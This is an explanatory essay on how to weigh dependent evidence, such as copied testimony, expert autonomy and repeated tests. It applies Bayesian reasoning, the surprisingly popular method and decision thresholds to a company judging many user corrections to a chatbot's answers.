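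The example shows less than that, since the two results are equal only because the table puts a disagreement exactly midway between the other cases. If Danny predicted a storm only when both friends did, the same network would give 82% for two forecasts and 76% for one, just as if we had heard from both friends ourselves. The objection is right that the table describes what Danny does, and that the network can't show how he ought to weigh what he hears. A company has the same problem with its users, because it would need to know how they turn what they hear from friends and videos into a correction, and it usually has only the correction.

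### When dependence helps

Someone who knows another person's opinion can be a better source than someone who doesn't. *Integrating dependent evidence* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2018) describes two hypothetical experts, Bailey and Campbell, who investigate whether sabotage caused a plane crash. Sabotage initially has a 50% probability, and each expert is wrong 20% of the time when working alone. If Bailey reads Campbell's report first, her error rate falls to 10% when Campbell is right and rises to 40% when Campbell is wrong. The table shows the resulting probability of sabotage.

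| What we have heard | Bailey worked alone | Bailey read Campbell's report first |
|---|---|---|
| Only Bailey's report, which says sabotage | 80% | 84% |
| Bailey says sabotage, Campbell says not | 50% | 60% |
| Both say sabotage | 94% | 90% |

If we have only Bailey's report, it is better for her to have read Campbell's, because hers then reflects what both experts found. If the two disagree, Bailey has rejected an opinion that usually helps her, which suggests that she had a good reason. The probability of this disagreement is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if there was sabotage and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 if there wasn't, so the odds are 3 to 2 in Bailey's favour. It is better for the experts to have worked separately only when they agree. *Dependencies in evidential reports* (Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical proof that dependence can help when reports are incomplete or contradict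 each other.

The 200 participants in the 2018 experiment mostly missed this. They estimated how Campbell's report would change Bailey's error rate, then said which arrangement was stronger evidence of sabotage. When the reports were incomplete or contradictory, their answers matched their own estimates no more often than chance.

A company could use this effect by looking for users who know about a popular correction and reject it. The judgment of someone who has watched the video about the seahorse emoji and still sides with the chatbot may be better evidence than that of someone who has never heard of the video. This works only if people who watch the video sometimes reject its claim when it is wrong.

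### Repeating one test

Varied evidence usually seems better than the same test repeated, but Bovens and Hartmann (2002) found exceptions in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. In one example, a hypothesis starts with even odds and predicts a result that occurs 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Each instrument for detecting the result has only a 20% chance of being sound. A sound instrument is always right, while an unsound one reports the result at random 20% of the time. Two positive reports from the same instrument make the hypothesis 80% likely, but one from each of two instruments makes it only 77% likely.

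The repeated test does better because it also tests the instrument. A useless instrument gives two positive reports in a row only 4% of the time, so two of them raise the chance that the instrument is sound from 20% to 76%. With two instruments, the chance that any one of them is sound rises only to 46%. If *r* is the chance that an instrument is sound and *a* is how often a useless one gives a positive report, repeating the test is better when

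(1 − a)(1 − r) > ½

In the example, the left side is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Since 1 − a can't exceed 1, repetition can be better only if the instrument is more likely to be useless than sound.

This doesn't apply to copied corrections, because the useless instrument gives a fresh random result each time, while a false post makes the same claim to everyone who reads it. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) shows that varied evidence regains its advantage if unreliable sources are systematically biased instead of random. Suppose that one in five useless instruments always gives a positive report and the others never do. A second positive report from the same instrument then leaves the probability of the hypothesis at 65%, while a positive report from a second instrument still raises it to 77%.

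However, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes find that repetition can again be better than variety when biased sources still respond to the truth to some extent. Which is better depends on how a source goes wrong. A programmer whose command fails because of an unstable connection learns something by running it again, but if the cause is an old version of the library, the programmer needs to try another machine.

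In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Asking the same model three times and taking the majority answer hardly reduced their measure of loss, because the model made nearly the same errors each time.

### Are autonomous experts more reliable when they agree?

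Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, argues that agreement among experts is a better guide to the truth when they are more autonomous, other things being equal. Experts are autonomous to the extent that other experts' verdicts don't directly influence their own. They can listen to a colleague's argument and judge it for themselves, but they don't simply take the colleague's word. For example, a doctor who gives a second opinion may set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and report only what the symptoms and tests suggest. A company could similarly ask users who correct its AI system what they saw for themselves.

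Dellsén doesn't claim that autonomy makes any one expert more accurate. The argument concerns groups, and measures their dependence as

P(all accept the hypothesis) / [P(expert 1 accepts it) × P(expert 2 accepts it) × …]

Dellsén compares two groups whose members are individually equally likely to accept a hypothesis. The more dependent group is then more likely to agree on it. Dellsén also assumes that if the hypothesis is true, both groups are equally likely to agree on it. By Bayes's rule,

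P(true | all accept) = P(true) × P(all accept | true) / P(all accept)

The top of the fraction is the same for both groups, but the bottom is larger for the dependent group, so that group's agreement is weaker evidence.

Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, objects to assuming that dependent and independent experts agree equally often on truths. Dependent experts agree more often overall, so under this assumption all of their extra agreement must be on falsehoods. Assuming equal agreement on falsehoods instead would make agreement between dependent experts the stronger evidence. For example, suppose a hypothesis is equally likely to be true or false, and each of two experts accepts it 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false.

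| How the two experts are related | Both accept it if true | Both accept it if false | Chance that it is true if both accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| They work separately | 64% | 4% | 94% |
| Dependent, with extra agreement only on falsehoods | 64% | 16% | 80% |
| Dependent, with extra agreement only on truths | 76% | 4% | 95% |
| One copies the other at random, three times in eight | 70% | 10% | 88% |

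The three dependent pairs all score 1.6 on Dellsén's measure, compared with 1.36 for the pair who work separately. Yet as evidence, the dependent pairs' agreement ranges from much weaker than the separate pair's to slightly stronger.

Wright reports Dellsén's reply that the comparison is meant only for groups that have already agreed. The last column covers only those groups, and one of the dependent pairs still does better. Dellsén also offers a weaker condition, which lets the dependent group agree more often on truths as long as its dependence is greater by a larger factor. Wright answers that this just excludes the dependent groups that are more reliable. The algebra supports Wright, because the weaker condition is equivalent to the conclusion if the individual experts are equally likely to accept the hypothesis.

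Dellsén's conclusion does hold for people who copy at random. In the last row, copying raises agreement on truths and agreement on falsehoods by six percentage points each. That is a small relative increase for truths but more than doubles agreement on falsehoods, so the likelihood ratio of agreement falls from 16 to 7. A company can therefore discount blind copies without making the assumption that Wright rejects.

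Wright's argument for independence is based on a wider range of critical viewpoints, and it doesn't require experts' verdicts to be statistically independent. If one expert explains to another why an alternative must be false, their verdicts become dependent but may also become more reliable.

### What a company could look for

A company can't observe how its users formed their opinions, but their corrections may contain clues.

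The most direct clue to whether corrections are independent is the source that users name, though links to ten different articles may all lead back to one press release. Thousands of users may also cite the same page because it is the right place to look, such as the official list of emoji. Their number then adds little evidence, but the page itself may settle the question. Specific details can also reveal a common origin, as Pilditch and colleagues point out. If Sue, Janice and Steve each say that John saw a bear on Tuesday at 10pm, they are probably describing one sighting, whereas if each says only that someone saw a bear, there could have been three.

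Repeated wording can also reveal copying, especially if it includes an unusual mistake. Suppose a post misspells an engineer's name in a way that one person in 200 would, and 60% of people who copy the post repeat the misspelling. Someone who copied the post is then 120 times as likely to make that misspelling as someone who didn't. Ordinary phrases are much weaker evidence, since there are few ways to write that a bridge opened in 1932. Wording can also mislead, because someone may check a claim carefully and then paste a sentence from the post to save time, while someone who checked nothing may ask a chatbot to rephrase the post.

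A sudden burst of corrections may mean that a post has gone viral or that the world has changed. After Maduro's capture, many people would have had good reason to make the same correction within hours. A burst may also reflect an increase in conversations about the subject. If corrections rise from 20 to 400 a day while those conversations rise from 2,000 to 40,000, the correction rate is still 1%. A steady flow of corrections doesn't prove independence either, because people can keep repeating an old misconception for years.

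Varied reasons are a better sign of independence. If one programmer reports an error message, another cites the release notes and a third quotes the library's author, a single mistake is less likely to explain all three corrections. But one long post could have listed all three reasons, with each reader repeating a different one. Users may also adopt a belief first and find reasons for it afterwards. And different reference works can contain the same false figure, as with the "zombie statistics".

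The company can also check whether it receives more corrections than copying would predict, in the spirit of Barnett's test. Suppose that 100,000 users received an answer and 10% of them had seen a post that called it wrong. If 5% of those who saw the post repeat it, and 0.1% of the others object even when the answer is right, the company should expect about 590 corrections of a right answer. If it receives 1,000, something else may explain the other 410. But if 9% of those who saw the post repeat it, the prediction rises to 990 and the surplus falls to 10. The company seldom has a good enough estimate of how many people repeat the post to tell these cases apart.

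It is safer to look at users the post couldn't have reached, such as those who wrote before it appeared or who live where nobody shared it. If they object just as often as everyone else, the post can't be the main reason for the corrections. But the users could still share an older misconception.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask each person for an answer and for an estimate of how many others will give it. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people reject it.

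Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 65 of 100 people say yes and expect, on average, that 90% of the group will say yes. The other 35 know about Harrisburg but realise that many people don't, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is

0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 70% = 83%

Only 65% actually say yes, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer. If a chatbot had correctly answered Harrisburg, this method would reject a correction that most users support.

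To explain why it works, the researchers imagine that 60% of people say yes in the real world, and that 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital. They suppose that people know both figures but not which world they live in, so people's predictions fall between the two. The actual share, 60%, is therefore lower than predicted, and the method chooses "no". If Philadelphia were the capital, the share would be 90%, which is higher than predicted, and the method would choose "yes".

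Across 490 questions, Prelec and colleagues' method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted nearly even splits and the method had less chance to change the result. In one test, art professionals judged whether works were worth more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of being right, but the majority had only a 10% chance. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare. A majority vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter, and the method corrects for that.

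The "surprisingly popular" method, which picks the answer that gets more support than people predicted, can fail when a false belief feels like inside knowledge. Suppose a viral post claims that a well-known fact is a myth, and 30% of users believe it. They think few people know the secret, so they predict that 10% will agree with them. The other 70% predict that 5% will believe the post. The average prediction is 6.5%, well below the actual 30%, so the method picks the false claim. Its developers acknowledge that misleading evidence can lead it to a wrong answer. They also warn that people could cheat by predicting low support for the answer they want to win, and suggest a scoring system that rewards honesty.

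Unprompted corrections don't include predictions, so a company would have to survey its users to use this method. It could ask a random sample whether the answer is wrong and what share of users will say so.

### A thousand corrections, six pieces of evidence

Suppose a chatbot says a bridge opened in 1931, and 1,000 users reply that it opened in 1932. If the company treated these as independent corrections with a likelihood ratio of 2 each, it would multiply the odds that the chatbot was wrong by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits.

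An employee then reads the corrections and finds that 940 of them repeat one post by an unknown author. The company gives the post a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and the copies no further weight. The other 60 users mention five separate grounds: a plaque, a dated postcard, a diary, a newspaper cutting and a book of local history. They describe these from memory, so the company gives each ground a ratio of only 2, however many users mention it. The total is

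1.5 × 2⁵ = 48

If the odds were 99 to 1 that the chatbot was right, they are now 99 to 48, and the chance of an error is about 33%. This calculation ignores users who stayed silent, including any who checked the plaque and saw 1931.

The result depends heavily on whether the grounds are separate. If the plaque's makers took the date from the book, the company has four grounds and a total of 24. If the post listed all five grounds and the 60 users chose different ones to repeat, only the 1.5 for the post remains, and the chance of an error is about 1.5%.

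The company may also have missed a second post. Suppose five separate grounds like these would all turn up for 32 in 100,000 wrong answers and 1 in 100,000 right ones, giving a combined likelihood ratio of 32. If an undiscovered post produces the same five grounds for another 1 in 100,000 of both right and wrong answers, the ratio falls to 33/2, or 16.5. If such posts affect 10 in 100,000 of each, it falls to 42/11, or about 4. So searching for a common origin can be more useful than collecting a few hundred more corrections.

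### Check the claim or act on the count

The company doesn't have to choose between the two dates on this evidence, because someone could look in the city's archive. Suppose that leaving a wrong date or replacing a right one does 100 units of harm, and that checking the archive would settle the question but take effort equivalent to 5 units of harm. If there is a 33% chance that the current date is wrong, the average harm is 33 units from leaving it, 67 from changing it, and 5 from checking it.

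Under these assumptions, a check is the best choice whenever the chance of an error is between 5% and 95%. Starting from odds of 99 to 1 that the chatbot is right, the corrections need a likelihood ratio of about 5 to justify a check. The post and two separate grounds give a ratio of 6, which is enough, but the post alone isn't. To change the date without a check, the company would need a ratio of about 1,900, which would take the post and eleven separate grounds.

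The table shows how these thresholds move when the costs change.

| Situation | Check if the chance of an error exceeds | Change without checking if it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes cost 100, a check costs 5 | 5% | 95% |
| Leaving a wrong answer costs 1,000 instead | 0.5% | 95% |
| Replacing a right answer costs 1,000 instead | 5% | 99.5% |
| Both mistakes cost 100, a check costs 60 | never | 50% |

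The second row might apply to a dangerous drug dose. If the chatbot gets one such answer in a hundred wrong, the company should check these answers before any user complains. In the last row, a check costs more than half as much as a mistake, so checking is never worthwhile and the company has to act on the corrections alone.

Li and Hai studied committees of AI models that vote to accept or reject answers. The more harmful it is to accept a bad answer, the more votes the best rule requires. On their scale, a simple majority rule had an average loss of 60.25. Basing the threshold on the harm from wrong decisions, while treating the models' errors as independent, reduced the loss to 52.50. Allowing for correlated errors as well reduced it to 50.77, so about four fifths of the improvement came from accounting for harm. But these committees had at most nine members, and treating errors as independent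 can do much more damage with a thousand users.

Li and Hai also show that if models' errors are more strongly correlated on bad answers than on good ones, their unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a split vote, as with unanimous witnesses at a biased line-up. A company that acts only after many users submit the same correction has a similar problem, because a viral post can prompt enough users to submit a false one overnight. The company could instead require several separate grounds for a correction before acting on it, and check a random sample of the corrections that meet this standard to learn how often they are right.
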